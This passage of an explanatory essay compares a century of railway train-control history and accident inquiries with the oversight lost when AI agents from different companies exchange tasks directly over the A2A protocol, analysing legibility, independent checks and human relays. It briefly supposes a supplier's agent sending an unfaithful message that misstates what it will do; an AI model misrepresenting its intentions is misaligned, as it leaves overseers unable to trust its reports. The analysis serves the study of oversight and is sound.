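# Oversight lost when AI agents communicate directly: what a century of train control shows

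## From drivers reading signals to machines exchanging messages

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a company's stock database, observes the result and repeats. For most of the short history of language models, a person read what one system produced and decided what to pass to the next. Some companies now let their agents send requests, data and instructions directly to other companies' agents through an agent-to-agent protocol, a shared format and set of rules for finding one another, delegating tasks and returning results.

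The person removed from this arrangement was a human relay, someone through whom a message or instruction had to pass before a machine acted on it. A relay is slow and costs a salary, but also provides part of an organisation's oversight, meaning responsible people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, stop or correct it, and hold someone to account. It is hard to tell from AI agents alone how much oversight is lost when the relay is removed, and how much of it engineers can rebuild in equipment, because few firms have run agents without a relay for long.

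Railways have a longer record. Drivers once read signals beside the track and drove accordingly. Over about a century, railways handed much of that work to equipment that sends permissions to trains and enforces them, and accident inquiries recorded what went wrong during the change. A train is far simpler than a language model negotiating in English, so the comparison needs testing.

### Train control in stages

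Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so a train at speed usually needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Early railways kept trains apart by a time interval, which gave no protection if the first train broke down. In the second half of the nineteenth century they changed to block working. Engineers divided the line into sections, called blocks, and signallers admitted one train at a time to each, using the telegraph to offer trains to the next signal box and accept them from the previous one. A stop signal stood at the entrance to each block. Further back, a distant signal could warn the driver that the stop signal ahead might be showing danger.

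Equipment limited what signallers could do quite early. An interlocking prevents anyone from setting conflicting routes. In its first form, pulling the lever for one route slid metal bars that locked the levers for every conflicting route. From the 1870s, some railways also installed track circuits, which use an electric current in the rails to detect whether a train is on a section of track. Nothing on the train restrained drivers in this way or acted if they failed to. They had to see the signal, pick out the one that applied to their own track, remember the gradients and curves ahead, and choose when to brake and how hard.

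The mechanical train stop, which urban railways adopted around 1900, took away the driver's decision whether to stop at a red signal. A movable arm stands beside the signal. While the signal is red, the arm sits in the path of a lever on the train. If the train runs past the signal, the lever hits the arm, which opens the brake pipe and applies the emergency brake. When the signal clears, the arm swings out of the way. The New York City Subway still uses such arms. Drivers kept full control of their speed up to the signal. Because the arm stops a train only after it has passed the signal, engineers have to keep a stretch of track beyond the signal empty for the train to stop in.

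The Great Western Railway in Britain chose to warn the driver earlier and leave the decision with him. Its system, introduced in 1906, used a metal ramp between the rails on the approach to each distant signal. A shoe under the locomotive touched the ramp. If the signal was clear, a current in the ramp rang a bell in the cab and held the brakes off. If the signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current, a siren sounded, and the brakes came on unless the driver cancelled the warning. After cancelling it, he was in sole charge again. The equipment registered that he had responded but could not check that he then slowed down.

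Cab signals moved the indication onto the train. From the 1920s, American railways sent coded currents through the rails. Coils on the locomotive picked them up, and a panel in the cab continuously displayed the state of the line ahead. High-speed lines made some form of cab signalling unavoidable, because a train at 300 km/h covers 83 metres every second, which leaves the driver very little time to read a lineside signal. Such a train also needs a long distance to stop. At a constant deceleration *a*, a train moving at speed *v* stops in a distance *d* = *v*²/2*a*, so braking from 300 km/h at 0.5 metres per second squared takes almost 7 kilometres. But with a cab signal alone, the driver still decides when to brake.

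Automatic train protection enforces the speed. The computer on the train rearranges the same formula to find the highest safe speed, which is the square root of 2*ad* when a distance *d* is left before the stopping point. At the deceleration above, that is about 114 km/h with one kilometre to go and 57 km/h with 250 metres to go. Plotted against distance, these speeds form a braking curve. The driver controls the train while its speed is below the curve, but if it goes above, the computer applies the brakes and the driver cannot override it. Real systems add margins for gradients, for the delay before the brakes take effect and for errors in measuring position. In many of them the driver types in the train's weight and brake type before departure, so the calculation still depends on what a person enters. Some older systems update only when the train passes a magnet beside the track, so a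 driver who sees the signal ahead turn green must keep to the old, slower curve until the next magnet.

European countries built several such systems, and none of them worked with the others. For trains that crossed a border, railways either changed the locomotive or used one that carried two or three sets of equipment. The European Train Control System (ETCS), in service since 2002, is the common replacement. ETCS Level 2 sends permissions to the train by radio, so a railway can remove its lineside signals. Some railways keep them for trains without ETCS equipment.

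### One permission from end to end

An ETCS Level 2 train receives a movement authority, which is permission to travel over a stated stretch of track, up to a stated limit. A signaller, or software working from the timetable, first requests a route. The interlocking moves the points, locks them, checks that the track ahead is clear and rules out every conflicting route. It then reports the locked route to the radio block centre, a trackside computer that issues authorities to all the trains in its area.

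The radio block centre has to match that route to a particular train. Each train regularly radios its position as a distance from the last balise it passed. Balises are small transponders fixed between the rails. The centre uses the route and position to compose a message containing the distance the train may travel and the speed limits and gradients on the way. It sends the message over a railway version of the mobile phone network, with a cryptographic code that lets the train's computer confirm that the message came from the centre and that nobody altered it in transit.

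The onboard computer checks the code, discards the message if it is out of date, and otherwise calculates new braking curves from the distance, the gradients and the train's own braking data. The driver sees the result of this calculation but not the message itself. The display shows a speed dial marked with the permitted speed, and the distance to the next point where that speed falls. If the train exceeds the permitted speed, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes. As the train advances, it reports its new position, and the centre normally sends a longer authority before the driver needs to slow for the end of the old one.

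The driver of such a train still controls it below the permitted speed, looks out for people and obstacles that the equipment does not detect, and takes over when something breaks. But the driver is no longer a relay in the sense defined above, because the permission has already taken effect by the time he or she sees it. Under lineside signals, a driver who looked away could take the train past a red light, since the instruction reached the brakes only through a person. Under Level 2, the train stops at its limit even if nobody is looking at the display.

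### Trains without drivers

Metros have gone further, because they run closed fleets on lines they can fence off. Lille in northern France opened a metro with no staff on board in 1983, and other cities have followed. The metro industry rates each line by its grade of automation, a standard scale that runs from driver-operated trains to trains with no staff on board.

| Grade | Who starts and stops the train | Who closes the doors | Who acts on board in a disruption |
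|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, on sight, like a tram in a street | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with automatic train protection | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Equipment | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Equipment | Attendant | Attendant |
| 4 | Equipment | Equipment | Nobody; equipment and control-room staff deal with it |

The scale measures who drives the train, not who carries the permission to move. An ETCS Level 2 train with a driver at the controls is only at grade 1, yet its movement authority already passes from machine to machine. At grade 4, people still set the timetable and watch the line from a control room. An organisation, including a company that uses AI agents, can therefore keep many of its staff even though they no longer relay permissions.

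### From copied text to delegated tasks

The corresponding changes in AI took a few years. In early 2023, a person using a chatbot had to pass on every message and carry out every action. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, "you become its hands", and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. A user who wanted two chatbots to cooperate copied the answer from one and pasted it into the other. The foundation, an industry body that looks after open standards for agents, presents this as a burden and a source of error, because a model that cannot see the result of a step has to guess it. But the user saw every step, because none happened without them.

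Tools removed that manual work. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an AI application to databases, files and other software. A model that used tools in a loop became an agent. The user now set a goal and perhaps approved some actions, and the agent worked within those bounds, much as a driver under automatic train protection drives within a limit. Developers then had one agent split up a job and hand the pieces to other agents, usually ones built by the same team.

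Handing work to an agent from another company was harder, because developers had to write special code for every pair of systems. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025 to replace that code with a common standard, and on 23 June it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). A rival protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, says version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong at the level of individual fields. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and already hosted MCP. A2A is a "Growth Stage" project there, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). By November the stable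 version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

The amount of traffic the protocol carries is less clear. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* reports more than 150 supporting organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists uses in production, including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which hands long-running tasks to the agents inside other companies' apps. Both foundations promote the standard, and an organisation can support a protocol without sending much through it. Dougherty (2026), who recommends A2A to other developers, writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that its usage remains low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine. Direct exchange between companies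 is probably at an early stage, with the rules in place before most of the traffic.

### An order for 500 pumps

Suppose a company that builds irrigation systems is running short of pumps. Its purchasing agent, which monitors the stock, works out that the company needs 500 more by 1 March and drafts a request. An employee in the purchasing department reads the draft and pastes it into a supplier's ordering page. The supplier's agent quotes €200 each for 500 pumps, €100,000 in all, with delivery in three weeks. The employee reads the quotation and copies it back to the purchasing agent, which compares it with earlier prices and recommends acceptance. She agrees and sends the acceptance. She has read every message between the two agents, and none was delivered until she passed it on.

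Under A2A, the two agents communicate directly. The Agentic AI Foundation says that agents using the protocol delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". The exchange uses four kinds of object.

The first is the agent card, a file that the supplier publishes at a fixed address on its website. It gives the names of the agent and the company behind it, the address for requests, how a caller must prove its identity, and a list of skills, each with a description and perhaps sample requests. The purchasing agent fetches the card and finds a skill for taking orders. Version 1.0 introduced an exact procedure for signing a card so that a caller can detect tampering, but the signature is optional.

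The purchasing agent then sends a message. A message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data, so the order might arrive as an English sentence, a form with a quantity field, or both. Every message also has a role, which marks its sender. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a published copy of the protocol's definitions, lists two working values: "agent" for the agent that does the work, and "user" for the client that requested it. The purchasing agent's order therefore carries the role "user", just as it would if an employee had typed it, and the field doesn't record whether a person has read the order.

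The supplier's agent may answer a simple question with a message. For an order, it would more likely open a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history. The purchasing agent can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open to receive each change as it happens, or give an address where the supplier's agent can send updates. When the task is done, the supplier's agent returns the result as an artifact. Here that is an order confirmation, perhaps as a document for people and a block of data for the purchasing system. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes messages, which agents use to discuss the work, from artifacts, which they use to deliver the results.

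A task is always in one of nine states.

| State | Kind | What it would mean for the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the order |
| Working | Active | It is checking stock and preparing the confirmation |
| Input required | Interrupted | It needs a detail, such as the voltage of the motors |
| Auth required | Interrupted | It needs a credential or an approval before going on |
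| Completed | Terminal | It has issued the confirmation |
| Failed | Terminal | An error ended the work |
| Canceled | Terminal | The order ended early, for instance because the buyer withdrew it |
| Rejected | Terminal | The supplier's agent declined the order |
| Unspecified | Neither | The state is unknown; the value exists mainly for technical reasons |

A task in a terminal state accepts no further messages. If the company discovers after completion that it needed 50 pumps, its agent has to start a new task to correct the mistake. A task can pause in either of the two interrupted states. The specification's description of "auth required" mentions only authentication, or proof of identity. Ghumare, in the second part of the guide, describes a broader use, in which an agent stops because it lacks a credential or a human approval and explains in a status message what it needs. The other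 agent can answer, negotiate or refuse. If it is working on a task for somebody else, it can also pause that task and pass the request up the chain. There may be a person at the top of the chain, but the "auth required" state does not guarantee it.

A2A assumes what its specification calls opaque execution. Agents cooperate on the basis of what they declare and send, and neither needs access to the other's memory, plans or tools. As Ghumare puts it, "You get a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through." Under MCP, by contrast, an agent uses a tool whose functions it can list. Opaque execution lets a supplier change its model or software without telling its customers, and keep its stock levels and lowest acceptable price private. For the purchasing company, the status "working" may cover a database query, a long chain of reasoning, or further delegation to agents at firms the company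 has never heard of. A radio block centre is also out of the driver's sight, but it runs to a published specification and sends a fixed set of messages, each with a defined meaning.

The same order can therefore begin with the purchasing agent fetching the card, sending the request and receiving a task. The supplier's agent pauses to ask about the voltage, and the purchasing agent answers from the company's records. The supplier's agent then issues a confirmation for 500 pumps at €100,000, and the purchasing system files it. If the company has set up its agent to refer approvals to the employee, and the supplier's agent asks for one, she will see a request partway through, with any explanation attached to it. Otherwise, she may not learn of the order until she finds the confirmation in the files or the pumps arrive.

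## What the person in the middle contributed, and where that person failed

How much the irrigation company loses when its employee no longer passes on the messages depends on what she did with them before passing them on, and the word "oversight" is too vague to specify that by itself.

### Oversight, control and monitoring

Control is the power to change what a system does, and monitoring is gathering information about it. Oversight needs both, because responsible people have to see and judge what a system does and be able to stop or correct it. A mechanical train stop controls a train even if nobody is on duty in the control room. A log of an agent's actions is a form of monitoring, but it gives a company no oversight of the agent if nobody there ever opens it.

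Other writers define control and oversight differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for setting policy or reviewing events afterwards. They call the two together "supervision". They draw on a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that some authors used control, monitoring and oversight interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan concluded that control includes the capacity to act directly, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may not lead to intervention.

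A human relay provides some control and some oversight. The employee can withhold an order before it takes effect, which Manheim and Homewood would count as control. She can also look back through last year's orders and ask why prices rose, which they would count as oversight. The wider definition covers both, because the company loses both if she goes. Two of Manheim and Homewood's points apply to either definition. To prevent harm, people need some means of control, since noticing a fault achieves nothing if they cannot act on it. They also need to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure.

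### Six things a relay can supply

What a relay contributes to oversight falls into six parts. They are worth separating because a system can keep some and lose others.

A message is legible if a person can read it and understand what it will cause, which takes more than familiar words. "Quantity: 500" is legible to the employee only if she knows whether the supplier counts single pumps or crates of ten.

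A check is independent if it does not fail from the same cause as the thing it checks. Suppose the stock database is wrong and the purchasing agent orders pumps that the company already has. If the employee saw a pallet of them arrive on Monday, she can catch the mistake because her knowledge didn't come from the database. She will miss it if she only checks the order against that database.

A relay also provides time to intervene. The intervention window runs from when someone can notice a fault until nobody can prevent the harm. It stays open while the draft order is on the employee's desk.

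Bounded permission is authority with a stated limit, such as a train's movement authority. In the purchasing department, it might be authority to spend up to €100,000 with an approved supplier. The employee can enforce the limit by refusing to pass on a larger order.

A safe stop is a known condition that the system reaches when something fails. If the employee is ill and nobody replaces her, the orders don't go out. The company may run short of pumps, but it will not buy thousands it doesn't need.

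Traceability means that people can reconstruct a decision afterwards and tie it to a responsible person. The acceptance she sent from her own account provides part of this, and her explanation of why she thought €200 was a reasonable price provides the rest.

### The clerk who copies without reading

Now suppose the company replaces the employee with a clerk who copies every message from one window to the other, promptly and accurately, without reading any of it. The organisation chart looks the same, and every order still passes through a person before it reaches the supplier.

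| Property | An employee who reads and judges | A clerk who copies without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Reads the order and knows what it will cause | Depends entirely on the message; the clerk would copy an unreadable code just as well |
| Independent check | Compares the order with what she knows | Never there |
| Time to intervene | A delay, during which she looks for faults | The delay remains, but is useful only if somebody else is looking |
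| Bounded permission | Refuses an order above the limit | No limit on what an order contains, only on how many the clerk can copy in a day |
| Safe stop | Orders stop if she is absent or if something looks wrong | Orders stop if the clerk is absent, but not if something looks wrong |
| Traceability | A record, a name and an explanation | A record and a name |

The clerk never checks the orders, but still delays them, interrupts them by going home, and leaves a record of what passed. Software could do all of this cheaply. The company could hold each order for an hour, suspend ordering on any day when no manager has logged in, and keep a copy of every message. It could then connect the agents directly without losing any check on the orders.

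The clerk may even do harm. Managers who know that a person handles every order may assume that the person examines each one, and so may not set a spending limit that they otherwise would have. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar case, in which someone's job is to approve a decision a computer has already made. They call this "a veneer of human oversight" on what is essentially an automated process.

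Perhaps nobody is quite like this clerk, since even a bored person would probably notice an order for 50,000 pumps. But noticing it requires reading it, and the protection comes from the reading. Standing between the two agents only creates the opportunity to read. Most real relays are probably somewhere between the employee and the clerk, and the same person can move from one to the other, for instance by reading the first fifty orders closely and skimming the next five hundred.

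### Does removing the relay remove oversight?

The simple argument against letting agents communicate directly has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the change, every message passed through a person before a machine acted on it.
2. That person could read each message, judge it, withhold it and answer for it later.
3. Under direct communication, messages no longer pass through that person.
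4. Therefore direct communication removes oversight.

The pump order satisfies the first and third premises. The weak point is the word "could" in the second premise, because the copying clerk could read the messages too. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the person reliably exercised judgement and that nothing in the new arrangement does the same job.

Let *r* be the share of harmful messages that the person catches, and *e* the share that equipment catches once the person has gone. Out of *N* harmful messages, *N*(1 − *r*) used to get through, and *N*(1 − *e*) get through now, so the change makes things worse only if *e* is smaller than *r*. The copying clerk catches none, so *r* is zero and the company loses nothing by removing the clerk. But if an employee catches 90 bad orders in 100 and a spending limit catches only 60, replacing the employee with the limit lets 40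 bad orders through instead of 10. If the company keeps both, and they fail independently, the number is *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*), which is 4.

These shares don't account for how serious each mistake is, and a spending limit catches expensive mistakes better than cheap ones. A larger problem is that few companies are likely to know *r* for their own staff. Railway accident inquiries at least show how a person in the middle fails.

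### Five drivers

| Accident | What the driver missed | Protection absent or out of use | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow and Wealdstone, London, 1952 | A caution signal, then two danger signals | No cab warning system on the line | 112 |
| Southall, London, 1997 | Two caution signals before a red | Warning system isolated; automatic train protection switched off | 7 |
| Ladbroke Grove, London, 1999 | A red signal | No automatic train protection on the train | 31 |
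| Chatsworth, California, 2008 | A red signal | No positive train control, the American form of automatic protection | 25 |
| Santiago de Compostela, Spain, 2013 | The place to brake for a curve | ETCS out of use on the train and absent from the last stretch of line | 80 |

At Harrow the driver had only his own attention to rely on. On a foggy October morning, his express from Perth passed a caution signal and two danger signals and hit a standing local train at 50 to 60 miles an hour. Another express ran into the wreckage a second or two later. The Ministry of Transport's *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953) estimated that the caution signal might have been in view for only about four seconds, although two other drivers had seen it without difficulty a few minutes earlier. The driver of the Perth express, who died in the collision, was experienced,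 had a good record and had responded correctly to a signal a few miles back. The report found no defect in the engine or the signals, no fault on the signalman's part and no likely illness. It could only suggest that the driver's concentration had lapsed, for a reason that "may have been quite trivial".

The cause at Chatsworth was clearer. The engineer (train driver) was exchanging text messages, which the rules forbade. He received seven and sent six between leaving the depot just after three o'clock and meeting a freight train head-on at 4.22, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010). The board named his failure to respond to a red signal as the probable cause and the lack of positive train control as a contributing one. It also said the privacy of the cab made it hard for managers to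 see whether crews obeyed the phone rule.

Both of the other London accidents happened on the line out of Paddington, where British Rail had been testing automatic train protection. The high-speed train at Southall had the equipment, but nobody had switched it on. Staff had also isolated the older system, which sounds a warning in the cab, because of a fault. The driver passed two caution signals without braking, and by the time he reacted to the red signal it was too late to avoid a freight train crossing his path. John Uff, who led the public inquiry, treated the driver's failure as the main cause but also criticised the maintenance and management failures that had left the warning system out of use.

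At Ladbroke Grove two years later, the warning system worked, but the recently qualified driver of a commuter train cancelled the warning and passed a red signal into the path of a high-speed train. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the signal was hard to see and that other drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years. Cancelling the warning showed only that the driver was awake enough to press a button, and pasting an order shows about as little about the person who pasted it. An accident at Norton Fitzwarren in 1940, which killed 27 people, had already exposed this weakness. According to the Ministry of Transport, the driver there had a warning system and did not use it.

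Every signal on the driver's route near Santiago was clear, but the timetable required him to slow from 200 km/h to 80 km/h for a sharp curve. He normally began slowing at a signal 3.6 kilometres before it. That evening, the train's guard telephoned him to ask about a platform at a later station, so that a family could get off more easily. They talked for 100 seconds, according to the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014). The train covered five and a half kilometres in that time. The driver applied the emergency brake about 220 metres before the curve, and the train derailed at 179 km/h.

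Slowing from 199 to 80 km/h (55.3 to 22.2 metres per second) at 0.5 metres per second squared takes (55.3² − 22.2²)/(2 × 0.5), or about 2.6 kilometres. That left him about one kilometre after the signal, or 19 seconds, to remember the curve, and he was on the telephone the whole time.

His train carried ETCS, but the operator, Renfe, had obtained permission to run without it after reliability problems, and ETCS coverage ended about four kilometres before the curve anyway. The older Spanish system he was using responded to signals. The signals were clear, so it sounded the "track clear" tone twice in the last few hundred metres, while the train was travelling at about 195 km/h.

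Human relays further from the cab also failed to pass on a warning. In December 2011, the month the line opened, a senior driver at Renfe wrote an assessment of the danger at the curve. At least nine people in the company knew about it. The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found no record that any of them referred it to the company's safety bodies or to Adif, which manages the track.

Responsibility ended up with the driver. *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (Railvolution, 2024) reports that a judge convicted both him and Adif's former head of operating safety in July 2024. In January 2026 an appeal court upheld the driver's sentence and acquitted the safety official, according to *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026). Having a person as the relay gave the court someone to hold to account, but it did not provide a second safeguard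 for the passengers when he was distracted.

### How far the accidents count against the relay

These five cases refute the claim that a person in the middle always exercises judgement, but they cannot show how often such a person fails, because inquiries investigate collisions and not the trains that stopped where they should. The inspector at Harrow warned against losing confidence in drivers, and noted that only one other passenger had died in a train accident in Britain that year. A driver who misses one danger signal in 100,000 is very reliable by most standards, but if a railway's drivers together meet a million such signals in a year, they will still miss ten at that rate.

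As far as the inquiries could tell, all five drivers failed to notice, misread or forgot an instruction to stop or slow down, and none deliberately disobeyed it. The employee in the purchasing department can fail in the same way, but she can also read an order carefully and approve it by mistake because the price looks reasonable and she doesn't know that the specification is wrong. Railway accidents are poor evidence about that second kind of error.

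Inattention also has different results in the two jobs. A train keeps moving when its driver is distracted, so the lapse is dangerous at once. A distracted employee may leave an order unsent, and then little happens. The danger is that she sends it unread. The train accidents are therefore most relevant to relays who must act to prevent harm, and to relays who pass messages on out of habit.

### What automatic protection changed

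If drivers' lapses caused a large share of deaths, equipment that catches those lapses should have saved lives. The inspector at Harrow estimated the effect in advance. From 1912 to 1952, the government held formal inquiries into 640 train accidents, which killed 1,416 people. A warning system might have prevented or mitigated 66 of these accidents, about 10% of the total, but those 66 caused 399 deaths, or 28%. They killed an average of six people each, while the others killed fewer than two. A driver who ignores a caution signal tends to reach the obstruction at full speed.

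The 28% estimate is uncertain. Harrow accounted for 112 of the 399 deaths, and without it the share falls to 22%. The inspector also counted Norton Fitzwarren as an accident that a warning should have prevented, although the driver there had one. He thought adding stronger equipment, such as train stops and continuous cab signals, would have raised the share only to 36%, at much greater cost. Most British railway companies had already decided in the 1930s that even a warning system was too expensive for the few accidents it would prevent.

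Cost decided the matter again in the 1990s. British Rail and Railtrack, the company that took over its tracks, estimated in 1994 that fitting automatic train protection across the country would cost £14 million for each life saved, when they considered £4 million good value. The railway chose the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which planners expected to remove about 70% of the risk that full protection would. Transmitters in the track make a train brake if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Unlike full protection, TPWS does not monitor the train's speed all the way to the signal, so a fast train may still pass a red signal before it stops.

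By the end of 2003, engineers had fitted TPWS to every train and more than 12,000 signals. Drivers passed markedly fewer signals at danger in the years that followed, but that count is an awkward measure of the equipment's effect. If TPWS stops a train 50 metres beyond a red signal and well short of any other train, the incident still goes into the total, so the equipment can prevent a collision without reducing the count. Better training can also reduce the count on its own.

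Fatal accidents are a more direct measure of safety. Andrew Evans, a statistician of transport safety at Imperial College London, has tracked them for decades. In *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, Evans (2020) found that 2019 was the twelfth calendar year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun in Britain. He estimated the underlying rate at 0.17 a year, or about one every six years. If such accidents occur at random at that rate, the chance of twelve clear years is *e*^(−0.17 × 12), or about 13%, so the railway was probably lucky as well as safe. The run ended in August 2020, when a train struck stones that heavy rain had washed onto the track at Carmont in Scotland, and three people died. Train protection is not designed to prevent that kind of accident.

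Britain introduced TPWS alongside other safety changes, so its effect cannot be isolated from the British totals. Turner (2024), writing for the country's rail regulator, lists what followed Ladbroke Grove: a new body for safety standards in 2003, a new accident investigation branch in 2005, rewritten standards and other compulsory safety measures. The effect of TPWS is also hard to judge because railways tend to install protection after a disaster. Disasters are rare, so the years after one usually look better whatever the railway does.

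Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, found that Europe's rate of fatal train accidents per train-kilometre was 77% lower in 2017 than in 1990. *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, breaks down his later figures by cause. Trains that passed signals at danger caused 40% of the accidents in the 1990s and 21% in the 2010s. Evans attributes this fall to the spread of train protection.

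In the 1990s there were 40 fatal accidents caused by passing a signal at danger for every 60 of other types, a ratio of 0.67. In the 2010s there were 21 for every 79, a ratio of 0.27, so these accidents became about 60% rarer relative to the others. This comparison removes the effect of anything that reduced all types of fatal accident equally. Stronger carriages, for example, make it more likely that everyone survives a collision, which then isn't counted as a fatal accident. The Harrow inspector thought that more all-steel coaches might have saved lives there.

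The figure of 60% is still only a rough guide to what the equipment achieved. It also includes the effect of clearer signals and better driver training, which reduce missed signals in particular. Train protection also prevents some derailments caused by speeding, but these are counted among the other types, which makes its effect look smaller than it was. The number of accidents is also small. Evans's model gave an expected 4.8 fatal collisions and derailments in Europe in 2015, according to PACTS, a British transport safety charity. At about that rate, a 21% share is roughly ten accidents in a decade. Even for all causes together, his estimate of the yearly decline to 2015 ranges from 3.8% to 7.2%.

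It is harder to calculate a rate from the American record. Within weeks of Chatsworth, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control on major freight railroads and on intercity and commuter passenger lines by the end of 2015, according to California's utilities regulator, CPUC. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railroads finished the required installation only at the end of 2020. Serious collisions are so rare that a few years without one would prove little. Single accidents provide more persuasive evidence. At Chatsworth, investigators knew where the red signal was and how the equipment responds to one, and the NTSB concluded that positive train control would have stopped the train in time.

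National totals of railway deaths help little with this question in any country. Evans estimates that train accidents cause only about 3% of railway deaths, even excluding suicides. Higgins (2025) reports in *Railway deaths in the EU fall in 2024* that most of the 750 people who died in railway accidents in the European Union that year were on the tracks without permission. No system that supervises drivers would have saved them. A single accident can also outweigh several good years. The president of Adif told the lower house of the Spanish parliament that an accident at Adamuz in southern Spain killed 46 people in January 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

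Almost all these figures compare a driver alone with a driver backed up by equipment. They are good evidence that a person should not be the only safeguard, but they do not measure what happens when the person leaves. Equipment also fails. In 2009 a faulty track circuit at Fort Totten in Washington did not detect a stationary train, and in 2017 trains on the Cambrian line in Wales ran without their temporary speed limits. For the company that buys pumps, the closest match to what the railways did would be to put a spending limit in the ordering system and have the employee keep reading the orders.

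## Whether people can read what the machines say to each other

Keeping the employee in the purchasing department helps only if the agents' messages are legible, meaning that she can tell from them what the agents are about to do. Legibility is easy to confuse with three other things: whether a message is readable (its words are familiar), whether it is faithful (it truthfully reflects what the sender will do), and whether anybody reads it.

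The employee can read "Same as last month, please", but she can't tell what it will cause unless she remembers last month's order. "We will dispatch on 1 March" is clear, but it is unfaithful if the supplier's agent does not plan to reserve the stock. Even a clear and truthful message can go unread.

### Plain words at Clayton Tunnel

On 25 August 1861, three trains left Brighton for London within about seven minutes. Their route ran through Clayton Tunnel, where two signalmen, Killick at the south end and Brown at the north, used a telegraph to keep each train from entering until the one ahead was out. A beat of its needle to the left meant a train had entered at the south end. A beat to the left and then one to the right meant it had come out.

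The signal at the south end failed to return to danger behind the first train, and the second train passed it. Killick waved a red flag, but he did not know that the second driver had seen it, stopped inside the tunnel and begun to back out. As the third train approached, Killick asked Brown whether the train was out. Brown thought he meant the first train, which had left the tunnel, and answered yes. Killick showed the third driver a white flag, which then meant "proceed", and that train hit the second one about 200 yards inside the tunnel. Twenty-three people died.

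Captain Tyler, the government inspector, concluded in his report that events happened in this order. *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, from Igniting the Flame of Unity, reproduces an adapted version of the report. Brown admitted the misunderstanding but said that Killick had asked the question only after the collision.

Killick could read Brown's answer and did so at once. The answer was true of the train Brown had in mind, but Killick was thinking of a different train, so Brown did not understand what his answer would cause.

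Tyler mostly blamed the system. A single needle served both lines, so it had to return to upright after each signal, and the men had to remember which trains were inside. He proposed one needle for each line, which a signalman would pin at "line clear" or "line blocked", and a separate instrument for questions and conversation. Brown would then have had "line blocked" in front of him when Killick asked his question, and a wrong answer on the other instrument would not have changed it. Tyler expected signalmen to chat on the train needles unless the company gave them "a recognised means of communication". An unclear message does no harm when it could refer to only one train, and Tyler noted that the old arrangement had worked safely for eight or nine years.

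### Fixed codes and repeat-back

A small vocabulary helps only if its terms are hard to confuse. In 1866 a goods train ran into a stationary coal train in a tunnel near Welwyn, north of London. The signalman at Welwyn had telegraphed to ask whether the line was clear. He swore that the answer was "Yes", while his colleague at the other end swore that he had sent "No", according to a press report in The Victorian Web's *Scene of the extraordinary accident in the Welwyn tunnel, Great Northern Railway*. The code for "no" differed from the code for "train out" only in the number of beats, and the official inquiry concluded that the Welwyn man had mistaken one for the other.

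Signallers in British signal boxes later exchanged standard bell codes. A signaller sent one beat to get the next signaller's attention, then four beats to ask whether the line was clear for an express. The next signaller accepted the train by repeating the four beats, so the first could hear whether the question had arrived correctly.

Railways carried both ideas over to speech. RSSB's *Communications manual* (2017), written for British railway staff, covers the phonetic alphabet, standard phrases and repeat-back, in which the receiver says the message back to the sender. In Australia, Sydney Trains' *NGE 204 Network communication* (2025) requires the two people to agree on what a message means before anyone acts on it. Sydney Trains' *NPR 721 Spoken and written communication* (2025) lists standard terms with fixed meanings, such as "negative" for "no" or "not correct". According to Network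 Rail's *Say again quiz handbook*, the main purpose of repeating a message is to make sure both people understand the critical facts and the action to follow.

Repeat-back catches a misheard number, but it cannot resolve a reference that both people leave ambiguous. If Killick had asked "Is the train out?" and Brown had replied "The train is out", the third train would still have gone in. Staff therefore also have to name the train or signal in full, but they sometimes don't. Sydney Trains' *Comms Sense* (2026) describes a driver who identified a signal as "3.22" instead of "SEIRA 3.22", although other signals nearby had similar numbers.

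A2A gives each task an identifier, which works something like a train number. Suppose the irrigation company has one task open for pumps and another for spare motors. If its agent asks "Is the order confirmed?" under the pump task's identifier, the supplier's agent can tell which order it means. Within a task, however, the agents may write whatever they like, including "same as last month."

### Why agents write in words, and what it costs

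Language models learn from text and produce text, so models from different companies could already communicate in ordinary language. Developers could also read the exchange afterwards to find out what had gone wrong. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, describes the record of such exchanges as both an audit log and a debugging tool.

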